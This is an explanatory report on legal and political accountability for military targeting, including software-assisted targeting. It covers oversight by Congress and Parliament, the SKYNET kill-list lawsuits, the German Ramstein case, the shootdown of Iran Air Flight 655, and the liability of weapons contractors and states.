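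### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. The majority chooses committee chairs, who set hearings and usually control subpoenas. Democrats who could only write letters about Minab will be able to demand the investigation report, the database warnings and the record of who bypassed those warnings. They will also write the first drafts of the 2028 defense act.

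Their control will not let them declassify documents, because the executive branch decides what is secret. A committee that obtains a document may still be unable to publish it. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation program for more than five years. In 2014 it published a redacted summary of about 500 pages, but the full report of more than 6,000 pages stayed secret. After an inquiry into Minab, legislators could likewise know what the commanders saw without being able to tell the families.

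Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber if the President vetoes them. A new AI rule has the best chance of meeting both requirements as part of the defense act, because many members of both parties want the act to pass. Trump vetoed the 2021 act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. That majority supported the bill as a whole, though, and might not hold in a dispute over one AI clause. Subpoenas and hearings do not need the President's signature, so the new majority will probably get more from investigations than from legislation in its first year.

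### The case against tighter rules

Hegseth argues for speed, writing in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department adopted a policy requiring vendors to permit "any lawful use" of their models. If China can find and strike a launcher in five minutes, an American force that needs twenty may lose its own ships while it waits for a review. Delay can also harm civilians if a tool that would have recognized a hospital is still awaiting approval. The argument for speed is much weaker for fixed targets like the one at Minab.

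Secrecy is also a fair concern, because a public account of a model's failures would help an enemy hide from it. If a report disclosed that the software struggles with vehicles under snow or netting, enemy crews would cover theirs with netting. But the department does not always treat details about its military AI as too sensitive to release. In June its chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration, filed in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If officials can disclose that in a civil case, they can probably tell a committee whether software helped select one school as a target.

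A third worry is that Congress will write rules into law while the technology is still immature. A statute that requires a particular test for image recognition might make little sense for AI agents two years later, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Bill Bender, a retired general who was once the Air Force's chief information officer, supports legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues propose a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. However, a busy or divided Congress might let a useful rule lapse by accident.

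The duty to keep records withstands all three objections best. Software can save its output without delaying a strike, the department can keep the log classified, and a requirement to preserve inputs and results does not limit which kind of model is used. Minimum review times and fixed accuracy thresholds are more vulnerable to the objections because they could slow operations or become outdated.

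### What the British Parliament can demand

UK ministers sit in Parliament and must regularly answer questions there, so a defense secretary cannot avoid the opposition for long. Ministers can still refuse to give details on grounds of national security. Parliament also has no annual defense policy act to which it could add rules on AI. It renews the Armed Forces Act at least every five years, but that act deals mainly with discipline and service life. The Ministry of Defence sets its AI rules as policy, and the government can send forces into action without a vote in Parliament.

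A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems, and called its report *Proceed with Caution*. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The government had to reply but could reject the recommendations, and it declined to adopt a definition.

Select committees can call for "persons, papers and records", but in practice ministers control what their officials disclose. The House of Commons as a whole has a stronger power to order the government, by a vote, to produce a document. In December 2018 it found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published the advice the next day. That was much faster than an American lawsuit over a subpoena. The House could do this because the government had no majority of its own. A British government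 usually has one and can defeat such a motion, whereas American voters can give control of Congress to the President's opponents, as they did in 2026.

Parliament relies on its Intelligence and Security Committee to examine secret material. The committee's members can read classified documents, but ministers can withhold some of them. The committee examined a British drone strike in Syria in 2015 that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. It saw the intelligence on the threat he posed and accepted that the threat was serious. But the government refused to hand over the papers on which ministers had based their decision, and the committee reported in 2017 that it could not fully assess how they had reached it.

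## Journalists who sued over an alleged place on a US kill list

Legislators can at least ask to see a target file, but a person who fears being in one has to go to court. In March 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government in Washington, alleging that it had put them on a list of terrorists it was prepared to kill. Zaidan had appeared in leaked slides about SKYNET, a program that scored people by their phone records. Kareem had survived five airstrikes in Syria in three months. Both lost, and no court decided whether either man was on the list.

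### What SKYNET measured

Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau and had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The slides came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden leaked them, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

In 2012, NSA analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They started with the phones of a handful of known couriers and had the software search 55 million Pakistani phone records for phones used in similar ways. The records were metadata, which showed who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Suspicious signs included frequent changes of SIM card, phones that only received calls, and overnight trips.

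SKYNET gave its highest score among phones traveling between Peshawar and Lahore to one that the analysts thought was probably Zaidan's. They had labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militant commanders visits the same towns as their couriers and calls some of the same people, so the program may have measured Zaidan's behavior correctly and still misled anyone who read the score as proof of membership. He already had a number in a government terrorism database, so the suspicion probably began before SKYNET picked him out.

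According to Best Practice AI's *Defense & National Security*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the NSA aimed to flag only 0.008% of innocent people while missing half of the real couriers. If each of the 55 million records stood for one innocent person's phone, the program would have flagged 4,400 of them at that rate. If Pakistan had 200 couriers, the program would have caught 100, and about 98% of the flagged phones would have belonged to innocent people. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". He said a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound.

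That headline overstates the evidence, because nothing public shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. Analysts may have used the scores to choose whose calls to monitor, since a courier can be more useful alive. The CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. But Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Zaidan's case depended on a link between the score and a decision to kill, which is missing from the public evidence.

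### Standing: the 2018 ruling

Kareem is an American who reported from rebel-held Syria. He says that in June 2016 strikes hit his office twice, hit a spot where he had been setting up for an interview, and destroyed a vehicle next to the one he was sitting in. In August a blast went off yards from his car. He inferred that the United States was trying to kill him.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes "Kill List" as a colloquial name for the people the government believes it may lawfully kill or capture under the 2001 law authorizing force against those behind the September 11 attacks. President Obama's 2013 guidance set out how senior officials nominated and approved these people. The journalists, who did not seek money, asked the court to declare their listing unlawful and to order the government to remove them,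 or at least to hear them first.

To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing. Standing requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that is traceable to the defendant and that a court could remedy. At the start of a case, the claimant only has to allege facts that make these things plausible, not prove them.

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* on June 13, 2018. The government objected to Zaidan's reliance on classified slides, but Collyer let him cite them because he had not learned of them through government work. She still found that he had no standing. She wrote that his argument would require her to accept that everyone on the SKYNET list was plausibly on the kill list too, and he had not named anyone on it whom the United States had attacked.

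This seems a little harsh. Zaidan had the top score on one route and an al-Qaeda label, so his risk may have been higher than that of the five-hundredth name, but he had no evidence of how much higher. The government could also have used a score to justify surveillance or capture, and he had sued only over the alleged decision to kill him.

Collyer allowed Kareem's case to continue. He had described five near misses and said that at least one involved a Hellfire missile, a type that US forces use. The government answered that many other forces in Syria had bombs. Collyer agreed that this was plausible, but held that Kareem only had to offer a plausible explanation, not the most likely one.

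### Political questions and Judge Brown's warning

Even a claimant with standing can lose under the political question doctrine, which bars courts from reviewing decisions that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. Two earlier cases shaped how Collyer applied it.

In 1998, US missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials said was making chemical weapons for bin Laden. The owners sued for compensation and for a retraction of statements linking them to al-Qaeda. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2010, holding that courts may decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act, but not whether military action was wise. The owners' claims would have required judges to reassess the reasons for the attack.

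The second case came from the Yemeni village of Khashamer, where a drone strike in August 2012 killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber. Salem was an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda days before the strike, and Waleed was a policeman, according to *Yemeni drone strike victims take their case to Germany's highest court*, a press release from the legal charity Reprieve. The lawyer Cori Crider argues in The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* that the strike almost certainly followed a software recommendation. She infers this from how US forces generally chose targets in Yemen. The United States has never formally acknowledged the strike.

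The appeals court dismissed the family's suit in 2017, following *El-Shifa*. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one, in which she accepted that precedent bound her but asked who would check the executive's power to kill by drone if judges would not. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and urged Congress and the executive to create clear rules and ways to hold officials to account.

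A government lawyer argued that the list was a matter for the executive alone, Courthouse News reported. Collyer accepted this for three of Kareem's six claims. Obama's guidance gave officials steps to follow but no test for who belonged on the list, so she had no standard for judging their choices. The claims that the listing violated various laws would also have required her to judge whether it was justified.

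She let Kareem's constitutional claims proceed. He was an American asking for a hearing before an attack, whereas the El-Shifa owners and the bin Ali Jaber family were foreigners contesting past strikes. The alleged decision to list him was also made around conference tables in Washington, far from any battlefield. Courts had refused such cases before, and Chesney (2018) wrote in *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* that the ruling deserved much more attention than it had received.

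### The state secrets privilege

The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read a written statement from Kareem in case officials had decided whether to target him or were considering it. He declined and asked to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. Without it, he would have had to guess what the analysts had misunderstood, although a plain account of his work and travels might have helped if they had relied on metadata. The offer also didn't give him a real way to challenge a decision, because nobody promised him an answer.

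When Kareem asked for evidence, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure could reasonably endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege personally. A judge then reviews the government's reasons, which are often given in secret declarations, and decides whether the case can go on without the information. If the plaintiff badly needs the evidence, the judge must examine those reasons more closely, but even the greatest need cannot override a valid claim of privilege.

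The acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence argued that a man who learned he was a target could evade attack and might work out how the agencies had watched him. Telling someone he was not a target could also do harm, because if the government reassured everyone who was not a target, its refusal to answer anyone else would reveal that they were.

Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Kareem v. Haspel*, in September 2019. She opened her opinion by suggesting that no right may be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. Kareem had proposed letting lawyers with security clearances handle the evidence, as in criminal trials. Collyer replied that the government chooses whether to prosecute and can drop a case to protect a secret, but a civil suit forces it into court as a defendant. Kareem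 would therefore have had a stronger right to see the evidence if the government had charged him with terrorism than if it had decided to kill him. Collyer wrote that any new procedure for people on the list would have to come from elsewhere, and cited an earlier ruling that pointed to Congress.

The Supreme Court established the modern form of the state secrets privilege in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. Unlike the judges in 1953, Collyer read classified declarations before ruling.

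### The 2021 appeal

At the appeal hearing in November 2020, the judges seemed divided. Judge Patricia Millett told the government's lawyer that he was claiming a power to "unilaterally decide to kill US citizens", according to Law Commentary's *Department of Justice Lawyer Argues the US Can Target/Kill American Citizens*. FindLaw reports that Judge Karen Henderson suspected Kareem had a delusion of grandeur, given how many bombs were falling on Syria at the time.

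But in January 2021, all three judges ruled that Kareem lacked standing. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021) wrote for the court that he had not plausibly alleged either that the United States launched any of the strikes or that any of them specifically targeted him. His lawyers had backed away from the claim about the Hellfire and conceded that nobody could yet be certain what the missile was. Syrian government forces were more likely to be responsible, because Kareem worked for an outlet that interviewed rebels, and UN investigators had found that those forces routinely targeted journalists.

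The court's reasoning is persuasive about who launched the strikes, but less convincing when it treats the presence of Kareem's colleagues as evidence that he was not the target. A missile meant for one person often hits a car or building with several people inside.

Because Kareem had no standing, the court canceled Collyer's ruling on the state secrets privilege and did not consider the privilege or the political question doctrine. In November 2021 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

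### Why a secret score makes standing hard to prove

Zaidan had evidence of a score and Kareem had evidence of attacks, but neither had evidence of both. To link a score to an attack, either man would have needed records showing how officials used scores when they nominated targets. The government held any such records, and a claimant can normally demand documents only after establishing standing.

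Suppose a former official revealed that agencies had nominated ten of SKYNET's top 500 for killing. Zaidan could then have alleged a risk of about 2%, or more if nominations clustered near the top. This would have given the judge a number to assess, though a court might still have found it too low, since the Supreme Court requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending" or at least a substantial risk. Most people with high scores could not make even this argument, because they would never learn that the program had scored them.

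The judges had reasonable grounds for restraint. If suspicion alone were enough to obtain documents, a militant commander could sue to find out whether anyone was watching him. Henderson warned that anyone with a phone, some contact with militants and several explosions nearby could then bring a case. Judges also have little training in assessing intelligence, and a mistaken order could protect someone planning an attack.

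These concerns are stronger for a strike that a commander must decide on within minutes than for a list that officials review over weeks. In 2010 Judge John Bates dismissed a suit to stop the US government from killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American al-Qaeda leader in Yemen. But he was troubled that the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but, by its own argument, did not need it to kill him. A US drone killed al-Awlaki the next year.

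### Ramstein: a duty without a remedy

Members of the bin Ali Jaber family also sued in Germany. US pilots controlled drones over Yemen through the Ramstein air base in southwestern Germany. The signals went by fiber-optic cable from the United States to Ramstein and then by satellite to the drones, according to German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). The curvature of the earth made a direct link impossible. Frau and Brunner's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026) reports that the US Air Force told the German defense ministry about the relay station in 2010 and 2011, and that Germany did not object.

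The family sued in 2014 and lost in the first court. In 2019 a higher court in Münster ordered Germany to make sure US drone operations through the base complied with international law. The ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reproduces the oral ruling, in which the Münster judges noted that the American court had never examined whether the strike was legal. Germany's top administrative court reversed the order in 2020, and the family took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

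That court ruled on July 15, 2025, that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of armed conflict, even in cases abroad. This can become a concrete duty to protect the lives of foreigners outside Germany from another state, on two conditions:

- **A sufficient link to Germany.** The German state's authority must be connected to the danger through a specific contribution of some weight.
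- **A serious risk of systematic violations.** Strong evidence must give real reason to fear that the other state systematically breaks the rules protecting life. A mere possibility is not enough.

The claimants lost on the second condition because the court found no serious risk of systematic violations. heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling* reports that civilian deaths alone did not establish such a risk. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* notes that the court therefore left open whether Germany was responsible for the US operations. Judges must also give great weight to the German government's view of what international law requires, as long as that view is tenable.

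ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), a statement from a human rights group, accused the court of failing to send a strong signal. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* argues that the court never properly applied its own test. Both complaints have some merit, because a government that wants to keep an ally's goodwill has an obvious reason to interpret the law leniently.

Even so, the German claimants got further than the American ones. The constitutional court dealt with admissibility in a few lines and treated whether a duty existed as part of the main question. A future claimant might argue that software that repeatedly mistakes reporters for couriers creates a systematic risk, but would need records of those errors, which the United States would hold.

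### Freedom-of-information suits

The Freedom of Information Act lets people avoid the standing problem. Anyone can request records from a US federal agency and sue if it refuses. The requester doesn't have to be a target, because the refusal itself is the injury. The agency must release the records unless an exemption applies, such as those for properly classified information and companies' trade secrets.

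These suits have revealed some of the rules on targeted killing. In 2014 an appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of the government's legal memo on killing al-Awlaki, partly because officials had already discussed its reasoning in public. In 2016, after a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the government released a redacted version of Obama's guidance. Kareem's lawyers used that document to describe how officials chose targets.

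No suit from 2025 or 2026 over AI targeting has surfaced, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. Recent suits have concerned other government uses of AI. In October 2025 the nonprofit Democracy Forward sued four federal agencies for records on AI in rulemaking, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In April 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued for records about agencies' use of Palantir's systems, in a case that concerns personal data.

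A requester would probably do better to ask for testing policies, error rates or a redacted investigation report than for one person's score, because an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has a file on a named person. That would leave someone like Zaidan no better informed. A lawsuit also cannot produce a record that nobody kept, which may be the problem with the Al-Qaim strike.

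## Iran Air Flight 655 and the liability of states and weapons makers

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike Zaidan and Kareem, the victims' families did not have to prove that someone had decided to attack. The United States admitted shooting down the airliner the same day, and the ship's computers had recorded the flight. Even so, no court ever decided whether the Navy, or the companies that made the ship's combat system, had been at fault.

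### What the computers recorded

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, which combines radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. Aegis can engage targets automatically in some modes, but that morning the crew identified the aircraft and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Aegis was in effect used for decision support.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the main facts in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Iranian gunboats had allegedly fired on a helicopter from the USS *Vincennes*, and the ship entered Iranian waters to attack them. Minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The *Vincennes* crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

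Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated several of the crew's errors in his first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the Navy's later findings. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* also covers the signals from the airliner's transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft.

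| Matter | What investigators found | What the crew or Crowe first reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 feet and climbing | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving |
| Speed | 400 to 475 miles per hour | More than 500 miles per hour |
| Route | Inside the air corridor | Outside the normal corridor |
| Transponder | A mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The crew of a nearby US warship, the *Sides*, also tracked the plane. They judged it harmless and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

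The display design made some of the mistakes easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a small separate display and work out whether it was rising or falling. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because an operator had apparently left the identification equipment aimed at the airport after the airliner took off.

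Later analysts also pointed to the track numbers the crew used to identify aircraft. Aegis had changed the airliner's number and reused the old one for a distant US Navy plane that was descending. Someone who asked about the old number could therefore have received accurate information about the Navy plane and taken it to describe the airliner.

### Why the inquiry cleared the crew

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report on August 19, less than seven weeks after the attack, and he and Crowe then released the findings to the press. The Minab inquiry has already taken far longer without a published result.

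Fogarty's team found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The inquiry suggested that stress had led people to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected. An official had already told ABC News that Aegis "functioned well" and that human error was mainly responsible (Los Angeles Times, *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*).

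Nobody faced discipline for the errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci and Crowe said that the mistakes were not due to negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility. One person had received an administrative censure, but a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file shows that Carlucci wanted it withdrawn.

At the same time, Carlucci announced changes to the devices that displayed critical information about approaching targets. That makes it harder to blame only the crew. A radar can measure an altitude correctly while the screen displays it so badly that a frightened operator misreads it. The finding that Aegis worked therefore showed only that its measurements were right. It was up to a court to decide whether a careful manufacturer would have designed the display differently.

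### Iran's claim against the United States

Iran sued the United States in May 1989 at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. It relied on aviation treaties and the two countries' 1955 friendship treaty. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and argued that its ship had acted in self-defense. President Reagan had sent Iran a note of deep regret but no formal apology, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

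The two governments settled in February 1996, before the judges had ruled on anything. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, which also covered unrelated claims. The families of the 248 Iranians who died were allotted $61.8 million of this, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States did not admit legal liability.

Iran's case depended on the law of state responsibility. In war, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. A state that breaches international law owes reparation, which can mean restoring what it took, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. When an officer approves a target that a program proposed, the approval is still an act of the state. A company's conduct is harder to attribute to the state, but it counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's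 instructions or under its control.

The claimant still has to prove a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is one. The Navy could argue that Rogers had only a few minutes to decide during a gun battle. Iran could answer that the crew of the *Sides* had the same few minutes and judged the aircraft correctly. The case settled before the court ruled on this question, which remains open for cases in which software contributes to a mistake.

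It has also become harder for Iran to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the 1955 treaty. Iran could not rely on that treaty over Minab, and aviation treaties do not cover a strike on a school. Families cannot bring such a case themselves, so they depend on a government that may prefer to drop it or trade it for something else.

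### Why the families lost in an American court

Some of the families sued in California without waiting for Iran's case. They accused the United States of operating the ship negligently and several companies of designing Aegis badly.

The defendants first argued that the attack was a political question that judges could not review. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, noting that the Supreme Court had reviewed a wartime naval decision in 1900, when it ruled that the US Navy must return two Spanish fishing boats. The families were also seeking only damages, which judges can award without telling a navy how to fight. The appeals court in Washington has been less willing to hear such claims, and it later ruled that judges could not review those brought by the owners of the El-Shifa plant.

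The families then lost because the US government was immune from their suit. Nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with several exceptions. The combatant activities exception bars claims arising from the combat activities of the armed forces "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran in 1988, but the court held that a significant armed conflict was enough. The same reasoning would apply to the strike on Minab.

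The judges gave three main reasons why Congress would want this exception:

- **Caution.** The threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful, but Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat.
- **Fairness.** War harms countless innocent people, and it would make little sense to compensate only those whom American negligence had harmed.
- **Punishment.** Damages partly serve to punish, and few Americans would want to punish service members for acts they took to protect their own lives.

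The court added that it made no difference whether the military had acted carefully or carelessly, or even whether it had shot down a civilian plane deliberately.

Companies do not have the government's immunity, but the judges dismissed the claims against them too. They reasoned that the exception exists because, in combat, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against. Allowing a claim against the makers of Aegis would have indirectly created such a duty.

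This part of the ruling is less convincing. An engineer who lays out a screen years before a battle has time to be careful, unlike a sailor making split-second decisions under fire, and punishing a company is different from punishing that sailor. *Koohi* kept the families from putting the altitude display before a jury. It also means that victims cannot use an American negligence suit to enforce anything like the duty of constant care in the law of armed conflict.

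### The government contractor defense

A weapons maker has a second defense, which also applies in peacetime and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

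Five of the nine justices held that federal law can protect the manufacturer in such a case. The government has immunity when its officials use their discretion, for example in trading safety against combat performance. If people could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, juries would second-guess the officials, and the government would pay through higher prices.

The Court set three conditions for this protection. Suppose a company sells the US Army a program that finds rocket launchers in drone video. The contract requires the program to find 90% of launchers in daylight. The company issues a new version every Friday, and no official approves the training data, the score threshold or the screen layout. One version mistakes water tankers for launchers, and an American missile kills two American soldiers in a tanker. Their families sue the company.

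1. **The government approved reasonably precise specifications.** This condition ensures that an official, and not just the company, considered the feature in dispute. The Court gave the example of a government that orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer remains liable for a missing safety feature, because nothing in the order prevented it from adding one. The 90% target is similar, since it sets a result and leaves the method to the company. In a later case about a Navy aircraft, the defense failed because the Navy had not approved precise specifications for the faulty part (Past Paper Hero, *Gray v. Lockheed Aeronautical Systems Co*). The company could reply that officers saw test results and kept installing the updates, but clicking "install" is weak evidence that they considered the threshold.
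2. **The equipment conformed to those specifications.** A court would need to know which version was running that day. The version might well conform, since it could still find 90% of launchers while wrongly flagging hundreds of tankers. The contract set no limit on false alarms.
3. **The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.** Without this condition, a company could protect itself by keeping quiet. If engineers had seen the error with tankers in testing, they had to report it. If they had never tested the program on tankers, they had nothing to report.

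The company would probably fail the first condition and lose the defense, though the soldiers' families would still have to prove that the program was defective and caused the deaths. Frequent updates weaken the defense because officials have less time to approve anything in detail. A vendor that wanted protection could ask an official to approve each threshold and important change. That would slow releases but leave a record of who had accepted the risk.

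In his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the defense protects a company however obvious the defect is, as long as the company missed it and the approved specifications were reasonably precise. This is a serious problem for AI, because a vendor can avoid learning about errors by testing less. Testing requirements in the contract would help prevent this.

### Contractors at war, from Abu Ghraib to Bagram

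*Boyle* protects companies from lawsuits over the design of equipment. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the appeals court in Washington extended protection to companies that supply people. Iraqis abused by guards and interrogators at the Abu Ghraib prison sued the contractors Titan and CACI, which had provided interpreters and interrogators. The court created a rule of "battlefield preemption", which barred suits over a contractor's part in combat activities if the contractor was integrated into them and the military kept command. The New York Law Journal's *Military Contractors Claim Mantle of Government to Defend Tort Suits* (2015) notes that the rule covered torture the military had not authorized. A software company could have hoped for the same protection for engineers working inside a targeting cell, even if they broke the Army's instructions.

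Three other Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in Virginia in 2008. Fortune (2024) reported that they accused its interrogators of conspiring with military police to "soften up" detainees. They did not claim that the interrogators had beaten them. The company asked judges more than twenty times to dismiss the case, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the men's lawyers. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury awarded each man $14 million, or $42 million in total.

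By then the only claims left were under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026. But in June, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that judges may not create new kinds of claim under that statute. On August 28, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit reversed its own decision and ordered the case dismissed, so CACI no longer had to pay. The judges rejected the men's argument that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, one of three 18th-century offenses that the Supreme Court had left open to claims.

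The *Cisco* case is closer to a dispute over targeting software than the Abu Ghraib case is. The plaintiffs said Cisco built surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to identify and arrest them for their religion. The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that the Alien Tort Statute gave them no claim, and that a separate law on torture does not cover people who only help the torturer. A foreign family therefore can't use either law to sue a vendor for assisting in a war crime.

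Ordinary negligence claims have become easier. In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at the US air base in Bagram, Afghanistan, blew himself up there. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had stopped to question him and suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise Nayeb, who had made his bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit under the battlefield rule from *Saleh*.

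In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* to let the suit against Fluor continue, rejecting the idea that combat automatically protects a contractor. The majority reasoned that *Boyle* protects a company when the government directed it to do the thing in dispute, whereas Fluor had allegedly done the opposite of what the Army required.

A software vendor's liability now depends heavily on who made the decision that caused the harm. The company has a strong defense if a commander orders it to lower a score threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 and civilians die as a result, but a much weaker one if an engineer lowers it without permission so that the program finds more targets. Palantir said over Minab that it is not responsible for the underlying data. That argument would help it in such a case if the military had supplied the false entry and the contract did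 not require the company to check it.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would try to blame the military, which is immune and would not be a party to the trial. Lawyers could demand secret documents and question commanders about their choices. He also noted that, under South Carolina's rules, Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault. These concerns are reasonable. A vendor could likewise end up paying for an intelligence agency's mistake, and contractors will probably charge more to cover the risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects them to reconsider their prices. But unlike the battlefield rule, the majority's rule gives a company a reason to follow its instructions.

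*Hencely* may do little for foreign victims. The plaintiff was an American soldier with an Army report that named the contractor as primarily responsible. The family of someone killed in a strike would usually have no such report, and the government might invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did against Kareem. The justices also did not rule on the holding in *Koohi* that weapons makers owe no duty of care to people under attack. Companies will rely on that holding, while families will argue that a program's bad design was the company's decision, not the military's. Until a court decides, vendors are more exposed to suits by injured American troops than to suits by civilians on the other side.

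### Condolence payments

When a court cannot order compensation, a military may still choose to pay. US forces can offer condolence payments to civilians they have harmed, as an expression of sympathy and without admitting fault. The older Foreign Claims Act lets the military settle some claims for accidents abroad, such as a truck hitting a pedestrian, but it excludes harm from combat.

A commander can pay within weeks, without waiting for an investigation to decide who was to blame, and the family does not need a lawyer. But the family has no right to a hearing or an appeal if the military offers very little or, as with al-Rawi's family, nothing.

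The payments are usually small. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. The families of wage earners on Flight 655 were due fifty times as much. The United States admitted that both attacks were mistakes. The amounts probably differed partly because Iran was pursuing its claim in an international court, whereas the families in Kunduz could only accept or refuse what they were offered.

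### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, has proposed making compensation mandatory. In a 2016 article on "war torts", Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that nobody had intended or recklessly risked. A tort is a wrong for which someone must pay the victim, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof argued that the state that used the weapon should be strictly liable for such a violation, meaning it must pay without proof of fault. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any act of war, lawful or unlawful.

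Under the broader version, a family from Minab would need to prove only that an American missile had killed their child. They would not have to find out who bypassed a warning or what Maven displayed. Al-Rawi's family could claim even if the car he was standing near was a lawful target.

States have accepted this kind of liability before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. But falling satellites rarely hurt anyone, while a major air campaign can kill thousands. The hardest obstacle is probably that the states that bomb most would have to agree to a system under which they would pay the most.

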